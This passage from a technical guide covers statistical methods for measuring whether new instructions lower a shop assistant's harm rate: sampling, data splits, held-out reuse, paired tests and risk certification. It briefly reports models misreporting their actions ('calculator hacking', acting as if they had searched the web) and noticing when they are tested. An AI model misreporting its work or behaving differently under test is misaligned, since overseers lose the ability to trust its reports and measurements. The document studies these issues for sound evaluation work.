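The unweighted rate is 61 out of 800, or 7.6%, which is not an estimate of the rate in real traffic. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or about 1.2%. Its standard error is about 0.2 points, and a simple random sample would need about 2,400 messages to be as precise. The sample can be this much smaller only if harm is concentrated in the group that the shop oversamples. One more harmful response in the second group would raise the estimate by 0.19 points, about as much as 11 more would in the first.

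The correction works only if the shop knows each group's share and samples at random within it. A test set made from past failures meets neither condition. Suppose each of 1,000 messages has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful response, and about 50 do. If the shop keeps those 50 and runs the unchanged instructions on them again, only two or three will draw a harmful response. The harm rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 5% although nothing has changed. Rerunning the old instructions alongside the new ones removes this false drop, but the set still over-represents the old instructions' weaknesses and may miss any that the new instructions introduce. OpenAI lists this kind of selection among the drawbacks of traditional safety evaluations.

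Williams and colleagues measured how much the choice of test prompts matters by trying to predict whether types of disallowed content would become more or less common in ChatGPT after a new model replaced the old one. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on random samples of recorded conversations got the direction right in 12 of them, while predictions based on prompts that earlier models had failed on got it right in only 7, about what guessing would achieve.

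Customers simulated by a language model are inexpensive and expose no private data, but they tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers often gave a name, e-mail address and order number in their first message, where a real customer might only ask for help with a return. Support agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The shop's assistant is supposed to ask for the order number and e-mail address before it looks anything up, and a test doesn't check that rule if the customer gives both without being asked.

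Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for retail tasks from the benchmark τ-Bench. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so no single correction would fix the error. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the language model that played the customer shifted the success rate by up to 9 points. Synthetic prompts are still useful for cases that are rare in the traffic, such as injury reports, but the result applies only to the written cases and does not estimate a rate for real traffic.

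A team can check how realistic its synthetic prompts are by having a judge compare them with real ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a test of this kind on 50 real sessions with a coding agent. An auditing model recreated each session from an instruction based on its first message, and a judge compared the copy with the original, once in each order. If a judge correctly picks out the shop's real messages far more than half the time, the synthetic ones differ from them in some visible way.

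Outsiders can repeat a test on a public benchmark, but the result supports a claim only about the benchmark's own prompts. Public collections of real conversations are closer to a deployer's traffic. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Rates of misbehaviour estimated from WildChat differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the six types of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. WildChat would therefore be a poor substitute for the traffic of a shop assistant that looks up accounts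 and pays refunds.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Williams and colleagues pick a random user message from recent traffic, cut off the conversation after it, and have the new model write the next response. A language-model judge then labels that response. The shop would instead keep the same model and generate one response under the old instructions and one under the new.

The method predicted the direction of large changes well but was less accurate on rates, which were often off by a factor of two or more. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2.

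Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. The conversations were a smaller problem, even though an older model had written the assistant's replies. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the shop, because its recorded conversations also contain replies written under the old instructions.

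Tools are harder to replay. A test must not pay real refunds, and looking up an order refunded since March will give a different result today. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 recorded coding sessions. At first, a second model shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. For the shop, this suggests using a dated copy of the order database and a dummy refund tool that records each request without paying it.

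Recorded conversations also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. Asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of production conversations as tests, but 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each group of traditional evaluations. The signs were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. On this measure and two related ones, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simpler check that counts how often the model mentions that it is being tested. This happened about as often on most of the developer's safety tests as on deployment prompts, with jailbreak tests as the exception. The report warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

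The recordings also support the earlier warning against using last month's harm rate as a baseline. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a model's life.

### Splits that leak

Suppose the shop assigns its 1,000 messages to the search, validation and held-out sets at random, half of them to the search set. No message is in two sets, but closely related messages can land in different sets. For example, five customers might write in after a courier loses a vanload of parcels. If one of their messages is in the held-out set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the search set is about 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The optimiser may then write a rule about the lost parcels, which will improve the held-out score but won't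 help next month, when nobody will ask about them.

Prompts may be near-duplicates because one customer makes the same demand in several wordings, or because the website fills in most of a message from a template. Several messages from one conversation are a worse problem, because the test for the sixth message includes the first five word for word, and the optimiser may have tuned on those.

To split by group, the shop labels each message with its customer, conversation, incident and template, links any two messages that share a label, and puts each linked cluster entirely in one set. Paraphrases carry no label, so the shop has to look for them, for example by having software list the most similar pairs for a person to check. The labels must be fairly specific. If "asks about a parcel" counted as a template, most of the 1,000 messages would form a single cluster. To keep topics apart in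 the deep-research study, Lumer and colleagues used the article behind each question as its label.

To split by date, the shop tunes on March and April and tests on May, dropping any conversation or incident that crosses the boundary. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, split problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by year. They tuned a prompt on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on the 30 from 2025. Validation accuracy rose by 6.2 points but test accuracy fell by 3.3, a difference of only one problem.

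| Split | Held-out messages | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of all messages | Harm on further messages from the same customers, incidents and weeks |
| By group | All messages from some customers and incidents | Harm with new customers and new incidents in the same period |
| By date | All messages after a cut-off | Harm in the following weeks, including ordinary drift |
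| By category | All messages of one kind, such as injury reports | Harm on a kind of request that the search never saw |

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The shop will use its new instructions only on future messages, so splitting by date, while keeping each incident and each conversation on one side of the split, fits its claim best. Removing every customer who appears in both periods could make the test unlike the shop's traffic, for example if a third of May's customers had also written in March.

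### New prompts and new kinds of prompt

The first three splits in the table test new messages of familiar kinds, and only the last tests an unfamiliar kind. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety patches for open models, divides each benchmark's prompts roughly 60:40 and describes the result as generalisation within the set of benchmarks, not transfer to a different distribution.

How the requests are split can make a large difference. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied choosing the least harmful of 44 models using 393 requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark with seven categories. They picked the model with the lowest harm rate on some of the requests, then compared its harm rate on the remaining requests with the lowest rate any model had on them. The chosen model's rate was about 3 points higher when the requests were split at random, and about 11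 points higher when whole categories were held out. A prompt search makes a similar choice among candidates, though candidates that share one model probably differ less than 44 separate models do.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar gap in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. He combined 18 collections of prompts and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. AUC was 0.997 on new prompts from familiar collections and 0.912 on prompts from unfamiliar ones. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so the detector could partly rely on the style of each collection. A tuned prompt could contain a similar shortcut, such as a rule that depends on a header the shop's contact form adds to every complaint.

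None of this weakens the claim about familiar kinds of message. If the shop also wants to know how its instructions handle unfamiliar kinds, it can run an extra search without injury reports and then test the resulting instructions on injury reports. It should still include injury reports in the search that produces the instructions it deploys.

### How a held-out set wears out

Once the shop revises its prompt because of a held-out result, the 300 messages have become part of the tuning.

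Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading the score on a reused held-out set can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random with 50/50 odds, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets. Comparing the two scores would not have revealed the overfitting, because the analyst had already used the held-out set to choose the attributes.

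Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the team and the held-out set. In the shop's terms it works like this:

1. The shop sets a threshold, say 2 points, and a budget, which is the number of times the program may reveal a held-out result. The program adds a small random amount to the threshold.
2. The team submits a candidate, and the program calculates its harm rate on the search set and on the held-out set.
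3. The program compares the gap between the two rates with the threshold, adding fresh noise each time.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the search-set rate, and the budget stays the same.
5. If the gap is above it, the program returns the held-out rate plus some noise, lowers the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. Once the budget has run out, the program stops answering.

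For a candidate with a harm rate of 1% on the search set and 2% on the held-out set, Thresholdout would usually return 1%. For a candidate with rates of 1% and 6%, it would return a value near 6%. The team learns very little about the held-out set unless a candidate has overfitted. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the false gain.

A shop would need too many held-out messages to get the formal guarantee. For 20 candidates, a budget of five, and answers within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 23 million. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

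A more practical idea from the same work is to limit how much each test result reveals. Suppose the team has tested nine candidates on the 300 messages and writes a tenth in response to the results. If each result was only "pass" or "fail", there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories, so a guarantee has to cover at most 512 versions of the tenth candidate. If each result was an exact count from 0 to 300, there are 301⁹, or about 2 × 10²². Using the bound from the earlier discussion of theory at 95% confidence, and splitting the 5% chance of error equally among the versions, the margin is 12 points with pass or fail results and 30 with exact counts. For a candidate fixed in advance, it is 7 points. These margins are worst cases.

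In practice, repeated use has often done less damage than this theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of images that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original methods of collection as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the change in error L between the old test set S, from distribution D, and the new test set S′, from distribution D′, into three parts:

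$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first part is the effect of reuse, the second is a difference between the distributions, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, even though researchers had had longer to tune them to the old images, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their new ImageNet images, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the new images were probably just slightly harder.

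This is only limited reassurance for the shop. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and the test sets were large. The shop has 300 messages and candidates that may differ by only one or two points, so chance can change their order. An optimiser can also gain far more from the test items themselves than from a score. When Mitra and Mahmud fed their test items back to the optimiser, accuracy reached 95.3% instead of 73.4%.

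Recht and colleagues' result also shows that repeating a procedure may not produce "the same distribution". They carefully followed a well-documented procedure and still got noticeably harder images. The models' ranking was far more stable than their scores, which is another reason to run the old and new instructions on the same messages and report the difference.

### Keeping the set sealed

The shop can manage most of this with access rights and a spreadsheet. Before the search begins, someone outside the tuning team draws the held-out messages, removes any that share an incident or conversation with the other sets, and stores them where neither the team nor the optimiser can read them. Restricting access is especially important if a coding agent runs the search, since it may read any file it can open. The same person runs the final test and reports only the results everyone agreed on beforehand,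 such as the two harm rates or whether the prompt passed.

A log should record the date of each test, the candidate, what the team learned and what it did next. The team's next step matters most, because it shows whether a result led to another revision and so used up the test messages. An abandoned run counts as a use if anyone saw its results.

To have new messages ready, the shop could set aside a random 300 each month, use the latest set for the final test and then add it to the validation data. Replacing the test set regularly also keeps it close to current traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better predictions.

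### What the result leaves out

Traffic changes after the test. Suppose the share of refund and account requests rises from 5% to 15% after Christmas, while the harm rate stays at 20% for those requests and 0.2% for the rest. The overall rate then rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, although the assistant is no worse at handling either group. The shop can calculate this in advance by changing the weights, and some statistical bounds allow for a limited shift. But reweighting old messages can't account for gift cards that the shop starts selling in June, or a new tool that lets the assistant change delivery addresses. Williams and colleagues similarly don't treat their forecasts as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

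The new instructions can also change the traffic. Customers the assistant keeps asking for an order number may start to include it, and customers it refuses may rephrase the request or phone instead. A replay can't show this because it reuses what customers already wrote. The result also doesn't cover people who deliberately adapt their messages to get round the new instructions, which Fomin treats as a separate question from distribution shift.

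## How many held-out prompts does the claim need, and how is it computed?

Suppose the shop has held out 400 messages and chosen one new set of instructions. It runs the old and new instructions once on each message. The judge labels 48 responses harmful under the old instructions and 28 under the new, so the measured harm rate falls from 12% to 7%. Another 400 messages would have given somewhat different counts, so the shop has to estimate how much the counts would vary.

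### One comparison worked through

The two totals are not enough for this. The shop also needs to know what happened to each message:

| | New: harmful | New: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: harmful | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Old: harmless | 10 | 342 | 352 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The label stayed the same for 360 messages. Thirty responses turned safe and ten turned harmful. Let d be 1 for a message that turned safe, −1 for one that turned harmful and 0 for the rest. The average of d is the reduction in the harm rate, and its standard error follows from the spread of d:

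$$\bar d = \frac{30-10}{400} = 0.05, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{30+10}{400} - 0.05^2}{400}} \approx 0.0156$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a reduction of 1.9 to 8.1 points. If the shop repeated the whole test many times on fresh messages, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true reduction. As a share of the old rate, harm fell by 42%, with an interval of roughly 18% to 58%.

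An analyst who saw only the two totals would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of messages. The standard error would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{400}} \approx 0.0207$$

and the interval would run from about 1.0 to 9.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the difference. The variance of a paired comparison is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice their covariance, so it shrinks whenever the same prompts tend to be difficult both times. In the shop's test the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.44, and pairing cuts the variance by 43% without a single extra response.

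McNemar's test answers a narrower question, which is whether the data are compatible with no change at all. If the two sets of instructions had the same true harm rate, each of the 40 changed labels would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0016. Counting coin tosses exactly, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 has a probability of 0.0022. Either way, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

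The evidence could have been weaker with the same totals. If 44 responses had turned safe and 24 had turned harmful, the reduction would still be 5 points, but the p-value would be 0.015 and the interval about 1.0 to 9.0 points. So a team that publishes its result should report all four cells of the table.

When few labels change, a paired test can detect a small difference. *FutureBench* (2026), which measures how often models adopt a false answer from a passage they are shown, compared prompts on 902 items. Under one alternative prompt, DeepSeek-V3 newly adopted the false answer on 22 items and stopped adopting it on 5. The rate rose by only 1.9 points, but the exact p-value is 0.002. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, also uses the exact version of the paired test because some of its counts of changed labels are small. It describes an unpaired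 test on such data as both invalid and less powerful.

### How many prompts to plan for

The shop can estimate before the test how many messages it will need. It first decides on the smallest true reduction δ that it wants to be able to detect. It also chooses the power, the chance of a statistically significant result if the reduction really is that large. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the number of messages is

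$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ_d², the variance of d, equals the share of messages whose label changes, minus δ². With the figures from the worked example, n is about 306, so 400 messages were a reasonable choice. If the old and new instructions ran on separate messages, each set of instructions would need about 540.

| True change in harm rate | Messages per arm, unpaired | Messages, paired (correlation 0.44) |
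|---|---|---|
| 12% to 7% | 540 | 310 |
| 6% to 3% | 750 | 430 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 1,350 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 13,750 |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar advantage for pairing in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The paired calculation required fewer prompts in every comparison, by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.)

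A team needs 1,028 shared prompts to tell 65% from 60% when the correlation is 0.3, but standard calculators make it easy to arrive at about half that number. Several popular tools give the number for a single arm of an unpaired test, and a user who multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation gets 515. That calculation leaves out the variance of the other arm.

The shop can estimate σ_d² from its validation messages by counting how many labels change between the old instructions and the chosen candidate. It should choose δ by judging how large a reduction would justify changing the instructions, rather than using the validation gain, which selection bias inflates. An inflated δ would make the planned test too small.

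A result can be significant even when the test was too small. In Kotawala's example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

The team should also fix the number of messages before it starts. If it keeps adding messages until the p-value drops below 0.05, its real false-positive rate will be higher than 5%. Some methods allow the team to check the results after every message, but in Kotawala's analysis they roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to reach.

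### Rare harm and small counts

A 12% harm rate would be alarming for most deployed assistants, and the lower rows of the table are closer to what a team will face. At those rates, a few hundred messages with no harmful responses are weak evidence. If the true harm rate is R and the messages are independent, the chance of no harmful response in 300 is (1 − R)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when R is just under 1%, so 300 harmless responses are still consistent with a harm rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n harmless responses the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 3/n. A team that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 messages with no harmful responses.

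Finding no harmful responses under the new instructions does not by itself show that harm fell, either. If the old instructions drew 3 harmful responses from the 300 messages and the new ones drew none, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.25. The test can reach significance at the 0.05 level only if at least six labels change, and if exactly six change, they must all change in the same direction.

The usual formula for an interval also fails. It assumes that the measured rate is roughly normally distributed, and with zero harmful responses it gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this happening on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. They drew the true scores evenly from 0 to 100%, and the intervals would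 contain the true rate less often if harm were rare. With a true harm rate of 1% and 100 messages, the shop would see no harmful responses 37% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true rate.

They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat R + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 harmful responses in 400, the normal formula gives −0.1% to 1.6%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 2.2%. For 0 in 300 it extends up to 1.3%, slightly above the rule of thumb because it is two-sided.

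Miller considers the normal approximation adequate when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues, writing partly in reply, advise against it below a few hundred. For harm, the number of prompts is a poor guide to whether the approximation is adequate, because 1,000 messages with two harmful responses carry very little information about the rate of harm. The number of harmful responses matters more, or in a paired comparison, the number of changed labels. The worked example has 40 changed labels, so its normal interval is sound. With eight, the shop should use the exact test and a paired Bayesian interval. In the paired simulations with few questions, only the Bayesian methods came close to their stated coverage.

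### Several responses to each prompt

Some of the 40 changed labels probably came from chance variation in the responses, not from the instructions. The shop can reduce this noise by averaging the labels of K responses to each message under each set of instructions. Miller splits the variance of the paired comparison as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{K}\right)$$

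The σ² terms measure how much responses to the same message vary, and ω² measures how much the true benefit of the new instructions differs between messages. Increasing K reduces only the contribution from the σ² terms.

Suppose response noise makes up two thirds of the shop's variance of 0.0975. Collecting five responses per message in each arm reduces the margin of error from 3.1 points to 2.1, and more repetition could not bring it below about 1.8. Those five repetitions require 4,000 responses in total. Using the same number of responses to test 2,000 different messages, with one response per arm, would give a margin of 1.4. New messages are therefore the better choice when they are available, but repetition helps when messages are scarce or a person has to prepare each one.

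Treating the 2,000 pairs of repeated responses as independent would also give a margin of 1.4 points, but that margin would be wrong because the pairs come from only 400 messages. The shop should average the labels for each message, then compute the standard error across messages.

How much repetition helps depends on the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that response noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test with one response per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated responses lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for models that solve about half the problems, so they don't carry over directly to rare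 harm.

The test should use the same temperature that customers will get, which is the setting that controls how random the responses are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove noise because that changes what the test measures. If every message had a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response, a model that always gave its most likely response could score 0%.

### Messages that belong together

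Splitting by group keeps related messages from landing in different sets, but the held-out set can still contain several messages about the same lost van. If the new instructions help with one of them, they will probably help with the others, so four such messages carry less information than four unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

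The inner sum adds the deviations within one cluster c, such as an incident, before squaring, so deviations in the same direction raise the standard error. If every cluster has one message, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Miller applied the single-model version to three benchmarks. The standard error rose by a factor of 1.1 on one and by a factor of more than 3 on another, where many questions refer to the same passage.

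For planning, a simpler formula is enough. If each cluster has m messages and the correlation of d within a cluster is ρ, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the shop's 400 messages came from 100 incidents with four messages each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1.9, so the 400 messages give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. The interval widens from 1.9–8.1 points to 0.8–9.2. The ordinary McNemar test would overstate the evidence here because it treats the 40 changed labels as independent.

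Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate school mathematics problems affects the variability of the score. The score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

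Resampling whole templates instead of single problems also allows for clusters, and it raised coverage to 85%. This method works poorly with few clusters because they are not enough to estimate how much clusters differ. On SWE-bench, resampling whole software repositories gave coverage of 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. To fix this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on similar problems and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for single-response scores back to between 93% and 98%. The shop could likewise estimate ρ from earlier months.

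Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of preliminary practices until March 31, 2026.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, go beyond correcting a standard error by fitting a model that separates the sources of variation and estimates each item's difficulty. The results depend on the model's assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple version of such a model assigns one common variance to all clusters, while Miller's formula works directly from the data, and suggests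 comparing the two.

### Prompt Risk Control

So far the shop has tested one candidate. Prompt Risk Control, the framework by Zollo and colleagues that separates the loss on a single response from the risk over a population, starts from a list of candidates and certifies as many as the data allow:

1. The team writes down its candidates and chooses a loss, a risk measure, the highest acceptable risk α and an error probability δ.
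2. It runs every candidate on the same n prompts, drawn independently from the population the deployment will meet.
3. It computes an upper bound on each candidate's risk.
4. It keeps the candidates whose bound is below α.

If P̂ is the set of candidates that remain, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(R(p) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } p \in \hat P\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability refers to the draw of the n prompts. With δ at 5%, at most one draw in twenty would let through even one candidate whose true risk is above α. Because the guarantee covers every surviving candidate, the team can reuse the same prompts to pick the most useful of those candidates. If P̂ is empty, the team has to improve its candidates or accept a higher α.

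When the risk is the average loss, the bound can come from Hoeffding's inequality, discussed earlier. The inequality assumes only that the loss has known limits, such as 0 and 1, so the bound is loose when harm is rare. Zollo and colleagues found that a refined version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, was tighter in a test with a code-writing model.

The framework also covers the worst-off share of users. Value at risk at 92.5% is the loss that 92.5% of responses do not exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average loss among the worst 7.5%. To bound either, the method first finds a curve that, with high probability, lies above the true losses at every percentile at once.

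The simplest such curve uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound. If the shop has graded scores for one candidate on 400 messages, then with 95% confidence the true 92.5th percentile is no higher than the measured 98.6th percentile, which is the sixth-worst score. The average of the worst 7.5% is much harder to bound. The method has to allow for the worst 6.1% of responses having the maximum loss of 1, so the bound can't be lower than about 0.8. Other bounds are tighter in the tail, but none of them reveals much about extreme responses when the test set is small. With yes-or-no labels, these measures add nothing because the harm rate already determines them.

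In their chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on 3,500 user messages. One classifier scored toxicity and another model scored helpfulness. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses score at most 0.05 for toxicity. To certify prompts, they used the Berk–Jones bound, one of the bounds that are tighter in the tail. On separate test messages, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful certified prompt met it.

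The two prompts were worded similarly. Both described a helpful chatbot, one as friendly and accurate and the other as kind and positive, and neither listed anything to refuse. A team could not have guessed which was safer by reading them. But the experiment shows only that the safety requirement changed which prompt was chosen. It did not compare certification with the simpler procedure of choosing a prompt and testing it once on held-out data.

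An extension covers some kinds of distribution shift. The shop would need judged responses to old messages, plus a set of unjudged new messages. A classifier learns to tell old messages from new ones, and its output shows which old messages resemble the new traffic. The method keeps those more often than the rest, computes the bound on the messages it keeps, and adds a correction for errors in the estimated resemblance. It assumes that the mix of messages has changed but the chance that a given message draws a harmful response has not, and that the old messages include every kind found in the new traffic.

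Zollo and colleagues tried this with about 40,000 ordinary messages as the old set and 39,000 deliberately hostile ones as the new. The ordinary bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, but the median on test messages was 0.00083, so the bound failed. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the measured median. Its guarantee is 90% because the resemblance estimate and the loss bound can each fail 5% of the time. Half of all responses are worse than the median, so a bound on it does little to rule out rare, serious harm.

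All of these guarantees depend on the judge. Zollo and colleagues require a loss that scores responses accurately. Correcting for a judge's known error rates takes a separate method, such as the one in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small set of human labels.

### The price of testing many candidates

If the shop divides its 5% chance of error equally among k candidates, a division known as the Bonferroni correction, the Hoeffding bound given earlier has a margin of

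$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| Candidates | Margin with 400 messages | Messages needed for a margin of 6.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 400 |
| 3 | 7.2 points | 550 |
| 25 | 8.8 points | 830 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 points | 1,320 |

The upper limit on the harm rate rises slowly with the number of candidates, k, because it depends on k only through its logarithm. For yes-or-no labels, the shop can get tighter limits from exact binomial bounds. At a measured harm rate of 7%, Hoeffding's upper limit is 13.1% for one candidate and 15.8% for 25, while the exact limits are about 9.5% and 11.5%.

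The same correction applies to McNemar's test. If the candidate in the worked example had been one of 25 that the shop compared with the old instructions on those 400 messages, the p-value would have to be below 0.05/25, or 0.002. The exact p-value of 0.0022 is well below the 0.05 threshold for a single candidate but slightly above this one.

Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/25, the next smallest with 0.05/24, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is looser because it controls only the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. It suits a search for promising candidates better than a decision to deploy one. *evalci* (2026), a software library, offers both procedures and applies them to every comparison, including any the user might prefer to leave out.

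The correction must also count candidates that the shop tried on these messages and abandoned. The shop can legitimately avoid the correction by naming a single main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* does this for one model and labels its other prompt comparisons exploratory.

### Choose and test, or certify several

Suppose the shop has 800 messages that no optimiser has seen, and 25 finished candidates. It could choose the best candidate on 400 messages and test only that one on the other 400, or it could use all 800 to certify as many of the 25 as possible. Hoeffding's margin is 6.1 points for the first option and 6.2 for the second, so they are almost equally precise.

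This near-tie follows from the formula. Splitting the messages in half doubles the variance, while certifying k candidates replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). The two effects are equal when k is 1/δ, or 20 candidates at 5% error. With fewer candidates, certifying gives a narrower margin than splitting. For the paired intervals in the worked example, which are already tighter, the two effects are equal at about nine candidates.

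Precision is rarely the deciding factor, though. Choosing and testing works after any search. The shop can run GEPA for a week, edit the result by hand and still compute a simple paired interval. It also needs fewer responses, about 10,800 compared with 20,000 for certifying all 25. Lumer and colleagues followed this procedure with their deep-research agent. Their reward was graded rather than binary, so McNemar's test did not apply. They resampled tasks to get the held-out interval, and checked significance with a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences.

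The weakness of this procedure is that it tests only one candidate. If that candidate fails, the shop has no certified alternative and needs new messages for the next attempt. If the shop certifies several candidates instead, its managers can choose among them on usefulness or cost, and can switch later without a new test as long as the traffic and the model stay the same. Certifying several suits a shop with a short list of candidates that people wrote in advance.

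It doesn't suit a search that is still running, because the candidates have to exist before the shop looks at the certifying messages. So a team can't certify GEPA's candidates on the validation set that guided its search.

Combining the two is often sensible. The shop can use validation data to cut the 25 candidates to three, then certify those three on the held-out messages. With 400 messages, the margin grows from 6.1 points for one candidate to 7.2 for three, and the shop has two candidates in reserve if its first choice fails.

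## Can the harm judge be trusted after a search has optimised against it?

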